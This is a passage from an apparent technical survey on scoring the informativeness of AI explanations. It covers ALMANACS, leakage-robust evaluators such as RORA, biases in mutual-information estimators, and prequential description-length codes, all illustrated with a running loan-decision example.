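*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) applies the same rule with a language model as the simulator. The benchmark consists of yes-or-no questions about invented situations on 12 topics, such as hiring decisions and moral dilemmas. Few have an objectively correct answer, so the simulator can't do well just by knowing the subject. Each question comes from a template with five gaps, and the test questions include phrases that never appear in the training questions. To predict the task model's answer to a test question, GPT-4 receives the ten most similar training questions, the probability that the task model answered yes to each, and explanations of those ten answers, but no explanation for the test question.

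GPT-4 predicts a probability, and the main score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the task model's probability of yes, *y*, and the prediction, *ŷ*:

*y* log (*y*/*ŷ*) + (1 − *y*) log ((1 − *y*)/(1 − *ŷ*))

A perfect forecast has zero divergence even if the model's answer is uncertain. If the model answers yes with probability 0.8 and GPT-4 predicts 0.6, the divergence is 0.13 bits. Mills and colleagues also report the difference between the probabilities, here 0.2, and a rank correlation. Both gave similar results.

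The experiment tested four kinds of explanation on two small open models. The counterfactual explanation was a similar question for which the model's probability of answering yes differed by more than 0.2 from its probability for the original question. The table gives the average divergence over all topics, and lower is better.

| Task model | No explanation | Counterfactual | Model's own reasons | Attention | Integrated gradients |
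|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-Alpaca, 3 billion parameters | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Vicuna, 7 billion parameters | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

No method reliably beat the run without explanations. Counterfactuals cut the divergence for Flan-Alpaca's answers about sycophancy from 0.19 to 0.15, but Vicuna's own reasons raised the divergence for its answers about situational awareness from 0.12 to 0.27.

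To test whether GPT-4 could use explanations at all, Mills and colleagues replaced the task model with a simple formula and wrote the explanations themselves. A rough description of what mattered reduced the divergence from 0.54 to 0.30, and the formula's exact weights reduced it to 0.16. So GPT-4 could apply a general rule it was given, but this doesn't show that it could work one out from ten explanations of single cases, as the main test required. Ten human predictors also gained no clear overall benefit from the explanations, although some kinds of explanation seemed to help them with hiring decisions.

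These results come from weak task models, and they do not show that explanations never help on unexplained cases. In the counterfactual tests by Mayne and colleagues, the simulator also sees no explanation of the case it must predict, but much stronger models' explanations of a closely similar case improved its accuracy. Because the two cases are so similar, the explanation does not have to generalise as far.

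### Training the evaluator to ignore the leak

RORA, the method that Jiang and colleagues propose, keeps the explanation in view at the test and tries to make the leaking part useless. For an explanation *R* whose leaking part is *R<sub>L</sub>*, the aim is to measure

*I<sub>V</sub>*(*R* without *R<sub>L</sub>* → *Y* | *X*)

which is the usable information that the rest of the explanation adds to the question. In their experiments *Y* is the correct answer, though it could equally be a task model's choice. The method has three stages:

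1. **Find the leak.** A very small model learns to predict the answer from the explanation alone, and integrated gradients show which words it relies on across the whole dataset. Jiang and colleagues keep this model small so that it picks up shortcuts and can't follow reasoning.
2. **Rewrite the leak.** A language model refills the flagged words once for each possible answer, while the recorded answer stays the same. A refusal might now appear once with "refused because debts exceed 40 per cent" and once with "approved because debts exceed 40 per cent".
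3. **Train on every version.** The evaluator learns from all the versions together, with a penalty if its predictions would need adjusting to suit one version over another. The word "refused" no longer predicts the decision, so the evaluator has to rely on the rest.

The score is the log probability that this evaluator gives to the answer, minus the log probability from a second evaluator that sees only the question.

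Blanking out the flagged words would be simpler, but a blank can also reveal the answer. In "the debts did ___ exceed the limit", the grammar shows that the missing word is probably "not". An evaluator trained on both blanked and original explanations could also learn to read the answer where it is visible and reason only where it isn't.

Jiang and colleagues compared RORA with LAS and with REV, which measures what an explanation adds to a bare restatement. Scores are comparable only within a column.

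| Explanation of a yes-or-no answer | No protection | RORA | REV | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts collected by people | 0.121 | 0.115 | −0.038 | 0.024 |
| The same facts plus the answer | 0.673 | 0.119 | 0.145 | Undefined |
| The question restated with its answer | 0.505 | 0.043 | −0.005 | 0.131 |
| The answer alone | 0.673 | 0.038 | 0.147 | Undefined |

Only RORA scores both sets of facts higher than both empty explanations, and adding the answer to the facts barely changes its score. REV gives its highest score to the answer alone. REV did better on ECQA, the multiple-choice questions used in its original tests, where human explanations scored 0.28 and the answer alone scored −0.01. But REV gave 0.44 to an explanation that only repeated the question, more than it gave the human explanations on either dataset.

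RORA also agreed with people better than REV did. Crowdworkers rated how much explanations from four language models added to the answers, and RORA ranked the models in the same order as the crowdworkers did. For individual explanations, the correlation with the human ratings was 0.36 for RORA and 0.05 for REV. As in REV's human tests, though, the crowdworkers did not have to predict anything.

However, RORA needs several trained models and two manually chosen settings. If the threshold for flagging words is too high, restatements keep some of their score. If the penalty in the third stage is too strong, the evaluator starts to ignore everything and all scores fall towards zero.

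### When a good reason implies the answer

The lender's true explanation is "the postcode is on this list" or "the postcode is not on this list". Either sentence predicts the decision without the application, so LAS counts both as leaking. RORA could make the same mistake. Its small model would quickly learn that "not" predicts approval, the rewriting stage would swap the two sentences, and the evaluator would learn to ignore the real reason. Jiang and colleagues say that wrongly flagged words usually survive because the language model tends to put the same word back. But they say this holds only for words without a strong link to the answer, and here "not" predicts the answer perfectly.

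The RORA paper acknowledges that leaking and legitimate content are hard to separate in ordinary language. In its test, RORA scored the human facts at 0.115, close to the 0.121 they got without protection, so it removed little of value there. Those facts were an easy case because they leave the reader to work out the answer. For GPT-4's explanations, the score fell from 0.50 to 0.28. Some of those explanations stated the answer outright, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from discounting sound reasoning that implied the answer.

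Here is how each test would treat the lender's two kinds of letter, for a broker who otherwise knows only the refusal rate:

| Test | "Refused, because the application was refused" | "The postcode is on this list" |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation shown at the test | 30 points | 30 points |
| LAS | Undefined, since every letter leaks | Undefined, since every letter leaks |
| RORA | Near zero | Near zero if it flags the wording |
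| Explanation withheld at the test | 0 points | Up to 30 points |

Withholding the explanation separates the two letters because the list of postcodes also applies to the next applicant. Nobody has to decide which words leak the answer. But a reason that applies only once gets no credit. "The passport you sent belongs to somebody else" may explain one refusal completely. If no later applicant sends the wrong passport, it scores zero, just like "refused, because the application was refused".

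## How information estimates overfit

An explanation that leaks nothing can still score high by accident. Mutual information is defined by how often applications, explanations and decisions occur together in the true distribution. A tester has only a sample from that distribution, and a simulator flexible enough to memorise the sample will fit patterns that the distribution doesn't contain, which inflates the estimate.

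Suppose a lender makes 16 decisions, half of them approvals, and prints a different string of random letters on each one as its explanation. The strings are unrelated to the decisions, so the true mutual information is 0. A tester builds a lookup table that matches each string to its decision, then scores the table on the same 16 decisions. Without the strings, the best forecast gives approval a probability of 1/2 each time, for a log loss of 1 bit per decision. With the table, every forecast is certain and correct, so the loss is 0. The tester therefore reports that the strings provide 1 bit per decision, the most any explanation of a two-way choice can provide.

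Prose explanations almost never repeat word for word, so a lookup table of real explanations would have the same flaw. More decisions would not help if each came with a newly worded explanation. Paninski (2003) proves in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information* that common estimators, if misapplied, can be arbitrarily far from the true information even with unlimited data.

He also warns that standard corrections can leave the bias in place. Entropies calculated from a sample are too low on average, so the Miller–Madow correction adds (*m* − 1)/2*N* nats to each one, where *N* is the number of observations and *m* is the number of distinct values among them. Suppose the tester calculates the information as *H*(*Y*) + *H*(*E*) − *H*(*Y*, *E*). For the 16 strings, the correction adds 1/32 nats to *H*(*Y*) and 15/32 nats to both *H*(*E*) and *H*(*Y*, *E*). The last two additions cancel,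 so the estimate rises from 1 bit to 1.05 bits, which is further from the truth and above the 1-bit maximum for a two-way choice.

Error bars do not reveal this overfitting. If the tester drops one decision at a time and recalculates the uncorrected estimate, the result is 0.997 bits every time, so a margin of error based on how much those results vary would be zero. Paninski likewise finds that standard confidence intervals drastically understate the error of common estimators.

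One approach is to sort the explanations into a limited number of groups before looking at the data. By the data processing inequality, the groups can't carry more information about the decisions than the explanations do, so the groups' true information is a lower bound on the explanations'. If the tester saw the decisions before choosing the groups, they could put all the explanations that came with approvals into one group, and the estimate would again be a false 1 bit.

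### Scoring on new decisions

The usual remedy is to score the simulator on decisions it did not learn from. These come with new strings, which aren't in the lookup table. If the simulator assigns probability 1/2 to each decision when the string is unknown, its loss is 1 bit and its gain is 0, which is correct. If it instead assigns probability 0.9 to the decision paired with the most similar known string, it will be right half the time. Its average loss will then be 1.74 bits, and memorising will have lowered its gain to −0.74 bits.

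This works only if the test cases are new in the respect that matters. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) trained neural networks to predict words' parts of speech from the internal representations of ELMo, an early language model. They also ran Hewitt and Liang's control, which gives each word a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. On new sentences, networks using one layer correctly predicted 97.5 per cent of the real tags and 91.9 per cent of the random ones. Networks using the lowest layer did better on the random tags, with 96.3 per cent correct against 93.7 per cent for the real ones. Most of the words in the new sentences had already appeared in training, so the networks could rely on memory.

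That experiment used grammatical labels as targets, but a test of explanations can fail in the same way. If every letter includes the applicant's reference number, and the same applicants appear in both the training and test data, the lookup table can still predict the test decisions. Keeping all of an applicant's decisions in either the training data or the test data prevents this.

### Why the gain can err in either direction

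Since a simulator's average log loss is the remaining entropy plus an excess that is never negative, held-out log loss is, in expectation, an upper bound on the conditional entropy. The gain from an explanation has no such guarantee, because it is the difference between two losses:

expected gain = *I*(*Y*; *E* | *X*) + excess without the explanation − excess with it

Suppose an ideal observer would lose 0.60 bits per decision without the explanations and 0.40 with them, so that the true information is 0.20 bits. The measured gain depends on how well the tester has trained each simulator:

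| Excess without explanations | Excess with explanations | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

A poorly trained baseline inflates the gain, and a poorly trained reader of explanations deflates it. Faults that affect both simulators equally cancel out.

Even the random strings can show a gain on held-out data if the baseline is bad enough. Suppose the tester holds out each of the 16 decisions in turn and trains on the other 15. When the held-out decision is an approval, only 7 of the other 15 are approvals, and the same goes for refusals. A baseline that predicts the training frequencies therefore always gives the actual decision a probability of 7/15, for a loss of 1.10 bits. The simulator that uses the strings hasn't been trained on the new string, so it assigns 1/2 and loses 1 bit. The strings appear to provide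 0.10 bits, but this gain comes entirely from the baseline's error.

If the task model is deterministic and the broker has the whole application, the true conditional information is 0, so the entire gain is a difference between excesses. The tester is then estimating usable information, and the relevant excess is the distance from the best forecaster in the chosen family.

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) recommends estimating mutual information as a difference of two log losses, but warns that the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound. On artificial data, the estimate was 4.19 nats when the true value was 4.13, and 104.18 when it was 106.29. On real text, the estimates were 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and 55 bits for English sentences and their German translations. After the pairs were shuffled so that the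 texts no longer matched, the estimates were −2.38 and −2.64 bits. Mutual information can't be negative, so these two values come from the models' errors.

Small gains are especially doubtful. Zhu and Rudzicz estimated that ChatGPT's explanations provided −0.0018 nats about the correct label with OpenAI's embedding, and that highlighted words provided 0.0029. They tuned the two predictors separately, which gives each a chance to reach its lowest loss. But for the highlighted words, the tuned learning rate was about 300 times higher for the baseline than for the predictor that read the explanation. A slight difference in how well the two trained could account for the 0.0029 nats.

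A shortcut in the baseline can also distort the gain. In REV, the baseline for sentence pairs was originally a template that joined the two sentences with "implies", "contradicts" or "is not related to". An evaluator could learn to read the answer from those words, bringing its loss so close to zero that an explanation could barely lower it further. Chen and colleagues had another model paraphrase the templates to make this harder.

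The test set adds sampling error of its own. McAllester and Stratos give a standard interval for a simulator whose loss on any one decision lies between 0 and *F*. With probability at least 1 − δ, its true average loss is within

*F* √(ln(2/δ) / 2*N*)

of its average on *N* test decisions. If the simulator never gives any decision a probability below 1 per cent, *F* is 6.64 bits. With 1,000 test decisions and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is 0.29 bits for each simulator. The actual error is usually smaller, because the formula allows for the worst case. Testing four times as many decisions halves the margin, but no number of test decisions reduces the excess caused by poor training.

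### Estimators with a ceiling

A simulator can predict an approval or refusal directly, but assigning a probability to every possible letter is much harder. To measure the information between two texts, such as an application and its explanation, researchers often use *variational* estimators, which train a network to tell real pairs from mismatched ones.

One of these is InfoNCE, the matching game that Zhu and Rudzicz used for relevance. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) proves that the InfoNCE estimate is a lower bound on the mutual information in expectation. With *K* applications and their letters in a batch, the estimate can't exceed log *K*. If a network always picks the right letter out of 64, the letters carry at least 6 bits of information about the applications. A batch of 64 can't show whether the network could also pick the right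 letter out of a million.

The estimate falls short even when the true information is well below that ceiling. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, prove that if the true information is *I* bits, the expected InfoNCE estimate is at most

*I* − log₂(1 + (2^*I* − 1)/*K*)

The formula gives these limits, in bits:

| True information | Highest estimate, batch of 4 | Highest estimate, batch of 64 |
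|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.19 | 1.93 |
| 5 | 1.87 | 4.43 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 5.91 |

A two-way choice carries at most 1 bit, so a batch of 64 loses almost nothing. For long texts, the ceiling can hide large differences between explanations. Ryu and colleagues propose adding rounds in which none of the letters belongs to the application, so that the network has to learn how strong a match is, not just which is strongest. They report much less bias, although the new estimate is no longer a guaranteed lower bound.

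Other estimators avoid the ceiling but are less stable. The Donsker–Varadhan formula takes the network's average score for real pairs and subtracts the logarithm of the average *exponentiated* score for mismatched pairs. A single mismatched pair with a huge score can dominate the second average. If such pairs make up one in *N* of all mismatched pairs, a sample of *N* will miss them at least a quarter of the time, and the estimate will then be too high. Poole and colleagues point out that MINE, a popular method based on this formula, therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower bound.

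Zhu and Rudzicz tried six estimators on the same explanations, and the average estimates ranged from −197 nats to 1.42 million nats. The lowest came from the difference of log losses, which had worked very well for McAllester and Stratos. They had used artificial data and tuned every estimator to get as close as possible to the known answer. Estimators can't be tuned this way on real explanations, because the right answer is unknown.

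Zhu and Rudzicz chose InfoNCE, which gave 2.06 nats, because its estimates varied least. Low variance is weak evidence that an estimator is accurate when its estimates have an upper limit. On artificial data where the true values were 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, InfoNCE's mean squared error was 41.08, compared with 44 for an estimator that always returned 0.

### What a sample can certify

A better estimator would not solve the whole problem, because McAllester and Stratos prove a limit that applies to all of them. Let *B* be any procedure that turns *N* independent samples of a pair (*X*, *Y*) into a number. Suppose that for every possible distribution of the pair, with probability at least 0.99,

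*B* ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

This makes *B* a *distribution-free* lower bound, one that assumes nothing about where the data come from. Then for any distribution, and any *N* of at least 50, with probability at least 0.96,

*B* ≤ 2 ln *N* + 5

where both sides are in nats.

The proof resembles the birthday problem. Suppose a tester reads 1,000 letters and finds no repeats. The lender might have an endless variety of letters, or it might draw them at random from a stock of about 70 million. A sample of 1,000 would probably contain no repeats in either case, so the tester can't tell which is true. Letters from a stock of 70 million can carry at most about 18 nats of information about anything. A procedure that has to be right in both cases therefore can't guarantee much more than that.

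For 1,000 samples, the theorem's limit is 18.8 nats, or 27 bits. This limit never matters for a choice between approval and refusal, which holds at most 1 bit, but it does when the task model's output is a long text. A distribution-free method would need about 10¹⁷ pairs to certify the 120 bits that McAllester and Stratos estimated for related news articles. They trained on 68,348 pairs, so their estimate has no such guarantee, though it may be close to the truth.

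For two-way choices, a tester can get a lower bound on *I*(*Y*; *E*) if the entropy of the choices is known, as Poole and colleagues note for bounds of this kind. Suppose the tester selects cases so that half are approvals, which makes the entropy 1 bit. If a simulator that reads only the explanations has a held-out loss of 0.7 bits, the explanations carry at least 0.3 bits about the choice, apart from sampling error. The conditional measure also needs *H*(*Y* | *X*). One decision per application isn't enough to estimate that, so the tester can run the lender's model on the same application many times and count how often the decision changes.

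A tester who only wants to compare two explanations of the same choices can compare the two held-out losses directly, because the baseline cancels out.

### Restraining the simulator

Most of the choices that limit memorising also limit what a simulator can learn, so each can push the score in either direction.

A small simulator has less room to store a lookup table. Voita and Titov observe that earlier researchers had to shrink their networks or their training data before real grammatical labels scored clearly better than random ones. But a small simulator may also fail to connect "Rule 7 applies" with a decision, and then a useful explanation gets no credit. Voita and Titov propose scoring by code length instead, which can be measured with prequential coding, among other methods. In their experiments, this made it unnecessary to tune the size of the network or the training data.

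With early stopping, the tester checks the loss on a separate development set during training and stops when it no longer improves. Voita and Titov halved the learning rate after each pass through the data that failed to set a new lowest loss, and stopped after four such passes in a row. They reported accuracy on a third set, because the development set had already influenced when training ended. The gain shrinks if the explanation-reader stops training too soon and grows if the baseline does.

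**Weight decay.** This adds a penalty for large weights to the training loss. McAllester and Stratos give a bound that helps to justify it. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true loss ≤ (10/9) × [training loss + (5*F*/*N*) × (‖θ‖²/2σ² + ln(1/δ))]

where *N* is now the number of training examples, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and both losses are averages over random noise of size σ added to the weights. Smaller weights bring the true loss closer to the training loss, and the penalty matters less as the training set grows. A version of the bound replaces the size of the weights with their distance from where training began, which suits a simulator that starts as a trained language model. Too strong a penalty keeps the simulator from learning to use the explanations at all, so the gain shrinks towards zero.

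If a simulator is overconfident, a tester can calibrate it by using the development set to learn how far to lower its confidence. This reduces the log loss without changing any guesses. The tester has to calibrate both the simulator that reads explanations and the one that doesn't, because calibrating only the first would credit the explanations with the improvement.

**Cross-validation.** When decisions are scarce, the tester can divide them into ten parts, train a simulator on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until every part has served as the test. This uses all the data, but each simulator trains on only nine-tenths of it, which usually raises both losses. Any two training sets also share most of their decisions, so the ten results aren't independent, and a margin of error that assumes they are will be too narrow.

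**Random explanations.** The most direct check is to shuffle the explanations among the decisions and repeat the whole procedure, including training and tuning. Shuffling breaks any link between an explanation and its decision, so the true information is zero and any remaining score comes from the method. McAllester and Stratos's shuffled articles scored −2.38 bits, compared with 120 bits for real pairs. If shuffled explanations in the loan office scored between −0.1 and 0.1 bits over many repeats, a score of 0.08 bits for the real explanations would not show that they carry information. This control shows whether the other measures against overfitting have worked, but it doesn't restrain the simulator itself.

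### Choosing the best of many explanations

Held-out data give an unbiased score for a single explanation method, but the best score out of many is still biased upward. Suppose a tester tries 100 ways of generating explanations, all of them meaningless, and tests each on the same 16 new decisions. Each simulator is in effect tossing a coin, and gets 8 right on average. The chance that a given one gets at least 12 right is only about 4 per cent, but the chance that at least one of the 100 does is 98 per cent. A tester who reports only the best result will almost certainly claim an accuracy of 75 per cent or more, even though the same method would average 8 right on another 16 decisions.

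A larger test set reduces the effect but does not remove it. With 1,000 decisions, the best of 100 coin-tossing simulators would typically be right about 54 per cent of the time. That apparent gain of four percentage points is twice the gain Hong and Roth measured for real explanations in their human study.

If the tester fixes the list of *M* candidates in advance, a wider margin of error can account for choosing among them. Replacing ln(2/δ) with ln(2*M*/δ) in the interval for held-out loss makes the interval valid for all the candidates at once. With 1,000 decisions, the margin grows from 0.29 bits for one candidate to 0.43 for 100 and 0.53 for 10,000. This no longer works if the tester reads the results, rewrites the explanations and tests them on the same decisions again, because each new version depends on the test data and the number of explanations that might have been tried is unknown.

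It is safer to choose the winner on one set of decisions and score it once on a separate set that wasn't used to choose it. The same applies to simulators, embeddings and training settings, since a tester can also pick whichever of these gives the best score. Zhu and Rudzicz divided 12,000 examples into 8,000 for training, 2,000 for choosing settings and 2,000 for the final scores. A tester with too few decisions for a third set can shuffle the explanations, rerun the search and record the best score, repeating this many times to see how good the best score gets by chance.

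Testing explanations on new decisions doesn't reveal whether they are overfitted to one simulator. Suppose a tester keeps the wording that most helps a particular language model, and that model predicts refusal whenever an explanation contains "regrettably". The chosen wording may score well because of this pattern, and it will score just as well on new applications. To find out whether it helps other simulators, the tester needs one that wasn't used to select the wording.

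## Prequential description length: counting the bits while the simulator learns

A tester who holds out a test set uses each decision for either training or testing, and scores the simulator only after training. A *prequential code* uses every decision for both. The simulator predicts each decision before learning from it, and the score is its total log loss. This total depends on how quickly the simulator learns as well as how well it predicts in the end, so an explanation can lower it by reducing the number of examples the broker needs.

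The code comes from the *minimum description length* (MDL) principle, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. Under this principle, the best hypothesis is the one that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting the description of the hypothesis itself. Regular data can be described briefly. If a thousand loan decisions follow from a list of a dozen postcodes, anyone with the applications can reconstruct every decision from the list. A thousand coin tosses almost never have such a summary, because there are far fewer short messages than possible sequences. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, use this counting argument to prove a limit on compression. For any coding scheme fixed in advance, the chance of fitting 1,000 tosses into fewer than 989 bits is less than 1 in 1,000.

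Counting the bits needed to describe the hypothesis guards against memorising. The lookup table that matched 16 random strings to 16 decisions predicted every decision, but a sender would need 16 bits to write down the table, as many as to send the decisions directly.

Neural networks make this difficult, because their weights can take far more bits to write down than the decisions do. In 1984, the statistician Philip Dawid argued for judging a statistical theory by its successive forecasts, each based only on earlier observations. He called this *prequential*, a blend of "predictive" and "sequential". The same year, Rissanen used such forecasts to build codes that avoid the problem because they never state the hypothesis.

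### Sending the decisions in blocks

Suppose the lender's head office wants to send the decisions to a branch. Both offices already have the applications, the explanations and a copy of the same untrained simulator.

1. They agree on a training procedure, including the random seed and a rule for when to stop.
2. Head office sends the first block of decisions with a uniform code, which treats all choices as equally likely. Each approval or refusal takes 1 bit.
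3. Head office and the branch each train their simulator on that block.
4. Head office encodes the next block using its simulator's forecasts. The branch's simulator makes the same forecasts, so the branch can decode the block.
5. Both retrain on all the decisions sent so far and go back to step 4, until no decisions remain.

Suppose there are *K* possible choices and *S* blocks, and block *i* ends with decision number *t<sub>i</sub>*. The code length is

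*L* = *t*<sub>1</sub> log₂ *K* − Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*n*</sub> log₂ *p<sub>i</sub>*(*y<sub>n</sub>* | *x<sub>n</sub>*, *e<sub>n</sub>*)

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the forecast of the simulator trained on the first *t<sub>i</sub>* decisions. The first sum runs over *i* from 1 to *S* − 1, and the second over the decisions in block *i* + 1. To get the code length without explanations, the tester removes *e<sub>n</sub>* and trains a second simulator on the applications alone.

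Head office never sends the simulator's weights because the branch can compute them. Both offices start their simulators from the same random seed and train them in the same way on the same decisions, so the weights end up the same. Agreeing on the training procedure beforehand takes some bits, but the number is the same with and without explanations, so it cancels when the two are compared.

Learning still adds bits to the code, mainly in the early blocks, where the simulator has trained on few decisions and forecasts poorly. Retraining after every decision would usually shorten the code, but computing time would grow with the square of the number of decisions, so retraining once per block is a compromise between code length and computing time.

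### A saving that the final score misses

Here is the code for 16 two-way decisions sent in blocks of 2, 2, 4 and 8:

| Decisions in block | Loss per decision, without explanations | Loss per decision, with explanations | Bits without | Bits with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| **Total: 16** | | | **8.6** | **6.6** |

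The explanations save 2 bits, all of them in the second and third blocks. An ordinary test that trained on the first eight decisions and tested on the last eight would show no gain, because both simulators have a loss of 0.3 bits per decision by then. But the simulator with explanations reaches that loss after four decisions, while the other needs eight.

Blier and Ollivier suggest dividing each total into the loss that the fully trained simulator would have on the same data and the extra loss added while it was learning. They interpret the extra loss as the information that the trained weights contain about the data. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves a formal version, in which the extra loss is an upper bound on the description length of the weights, measured relative to the weights that the training procedure tends to produce. Suppose that, after training on all 16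 decisions, each simulator would lose 0.3 bits per decision, or 4.8 bits over the whole set. The extra loss is then 3.8 bits without explanations and 1.8 bits with them. In this example, the explanations reduced the loss added during learning but did not improve the final forecasts.

Random strings don't shorten the code under this score, because each decision comes with a string that isn't yet in the lookup table. A simulator that assigns probability 1/2 whenever the string is unknown needs 16 bits for 16 decisions, the same as the uniform code. The overconfident simulator that relies on the most similar known string needs 26.3 bits on average.

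A small saving can still be luck. A saving of 2 bits means that the simulator with explanations gave the actual sequence of decisions four times the probability that the simulator without them did. If the decisions really followed the forecasts made without explanations, the chance of saving *k* bits or more would be at most 2<sup>−*k*</sup>, which is 1 in 4 for 2 bits and less than 1 in 1,000 for 10 bits. A tester who tries 100 kinds of explanation and reports the best one should require another log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits to keep the same limit on the chance of a lucky result.

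### Prequential and variational codes

Blier and Ollivier measured how well neural networks compress the correct labels of images, rather than a model's choices. They used MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs of objects. Each set has ten classes.

They compared the prequential code with a *variational code*, which does send the weights, but only as precisely as the task requires. The sender and receiver first agree on a spread of likely weights, α. The sender then chooses a narrower spread, β, that suits the data, and the code length is

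KL(β ‖ α) + average log loss for weights drawn from β

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, is the number of bits needed to describe the network. A weight that can vary widely without harming the predictions adds few bits.

| Code | Digits, thousands of bits | Photographs, thousands of bits |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 199 | 166 |
| Every weight at full precision, before sending any labels | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
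| Variational | 22.2 or 24.1 | 89.0 |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 45.3 |
| Prequential, with switching | 4.05 | 34.6 |

The prequential code for the digits is less than a fifth as long as the variational code, by either of the two variational figures the paper gives, and for the photographs it is about half as long. This surprised Blier and Ollivier, because variational training directly minimises the variational code length. Classical theory also predicts that the main kinds of code have nearly equal lengths on large samples, although neural networks don't meet its assumptions. They don't settle on a cause. The training may not have found the best β, or the simple family of spreads they used may have fitted the weights poorly.

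Their experiments also showed a weakness of prequential codes, the *catch-up phenomenon*. A large network can overfit badly when it has seen only a few examples, and the extra bits from those early forecasts stay in the total. On the photographs, one large network's forecasts beat uniform guessing after 1,000 labels, but its total code length didn't fall below the uniform code's until 5,000 labels. In a test of explanations, a simulator that reads long letters might overfit more at the start than one that reads only applications. A useful explanation could then appear to lengthen the code.

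The remedy is to switch between simulators, encoding each block with whichever does best on it. The sender also has to transmit which simulator it used, but this takes few bits. Switching between three networks and the uniform code cut the total for the photographs from 45,300 bits to 34,600. Switching between versions of a single network that had trained for different lengths of time cut it to 34,900.

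### What accuracy hid in probes

Voita and Titov applied both codes to *probes*, small predictors that learn to read some property from a network's internal states. The targets were the parts of speech of about 950,000 words, along with the control in which every word has a fixed random tag. The accuracies, some of which appeared earlier as an example of memorising, look quite different beside the prequential code lengths:

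| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Thousands of bits, real tags | Thousands of bits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First above it | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second above it | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

For the lowest layer, the probe predicts random tags more accurately than real ones, but the code for the random tags is much longer. The probe has to memorise the random tag for each word separately, and every word it hasn't yet learned adds to the code length. Real tags follow patterns that it can learn from a small part of the data and apply to the rest. By the end of training, the probe has seen most words, so its accuracy no longer reflects this difference.

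Code length was also less sensitive to the details of the experiment. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on the lowest layer, and accuracy gave the wrong result for eight of them and code length for none. Changing the random seed reversed the ranking of the two upper layers by accuracy, while their code lengths remained clearly different. The layers scored 97.48 and 97.31 per cent with one seed, and 97.38 and 97.48 per cent with another.

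The variational code agreed with the prequential code here, unlike in Blier and Ollivier's experiments. Voita and Titov suggest that the difference comes from the choice of variational method, since theirs removes units the probe doesn't need. The random tags needed a larger predictor as well as more data. On the second-lowest layer, a probe that started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each kept 55 and 35 units for the real tags, but 272 and 260 for the random ones.

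However, the probe on the lowest layer still compressed the random tags to about a seventeenth of the uniform code's length, because each word has the same tag every time it appears. The reference numbers of returning applicants would shorten the code for the same reason, so the tester still needs a control to tell which regularity the simulator found.

### Rissanen Data Analysis

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *Rissanen Data Analysis*, used prequential codes to test whether extra information makes a dataset's labels easier to learn. They imagine the shortest program that can produce all the labels from the inputs. A piece of information is useful if a program that can call on it is shorter. No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so they compare prequential code lengths instead:

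*L*(*y* | *x*, *f*) < *L*(*y* | *x*)

where *f* is the extra information, such as an explanation.

Perez and colleagues shuffle the examples and divide them into nine blocks. The first block ends after 64 examples, and each later endpoint is a fixed multiple of the one before. With 10,000 examples the multiple is about 1.88, so the blocks end after 64, 120, 226, 425, 800, 1,504, 2,828, 5,318 and 10,000 examples. Before each new block, they train a model on 90 per cent of the examples sent so far and use the other 10 per cent to choose its settings and decide when to stop training. They repeat the procedure with five random seeds and report the average and its standard error.

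To depend less on any one kind of model, they train several for each block and use whichever gives the shortest code. Specifying which of *M* models was used takes log₂ *M* bits per block. With ten models and eight blocks after the first, this adds 27 bits, which is small compared with the 15,850 bits a uniform code takes for 10,000 three-way labels.

They tested explanations on 10,000 examples from e-SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence may imply or contradict the other. In one example, the first sentence is "A man and a woman are dancing in the crowd" and the second is "A man and woman dance alone". The annotator marked the words that mattered and wrote "Being in a crowd means not alone". The ten models ranged from a simple word-counting classifier to RoBERTa Large. Perez and colleagues plot the code lengths for different inputs and compare them in words:

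| What the models read | Effect on the code |
|---|---|
| Both sentences, with the important words marked | Much shorter than for the sentences alone |
| The marked words, with all others hidden | Nearly as large a reduction |
| The unmarked words and the positions of the hidden marked words | Little better than the positions alone |
| The explanation alone | Much shorter than for the sentences alone |
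| The sentences and the explanation | Shorter still, but longer than for the sentences with marked words |

The control with positions alone matters because annotators might mark different patterns for different answers. The code was much shorter when the models could also read the words, so the positions don't account for the whole benefit. Perez and colleagues conclude that both marks and explanations help, but the explanations were harder for their models to use.

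The result for the explanation alone needs more caution, because some of the saving may come from learning how annotators word each answer. The annotators knew the correct answer when they wrote, and Hase and colleagues estimated that about 97 per cent of these explanations reveal it. A model that reads only "Being in a crowd means not alone" can guess that the two sentences being compared contradict each other.

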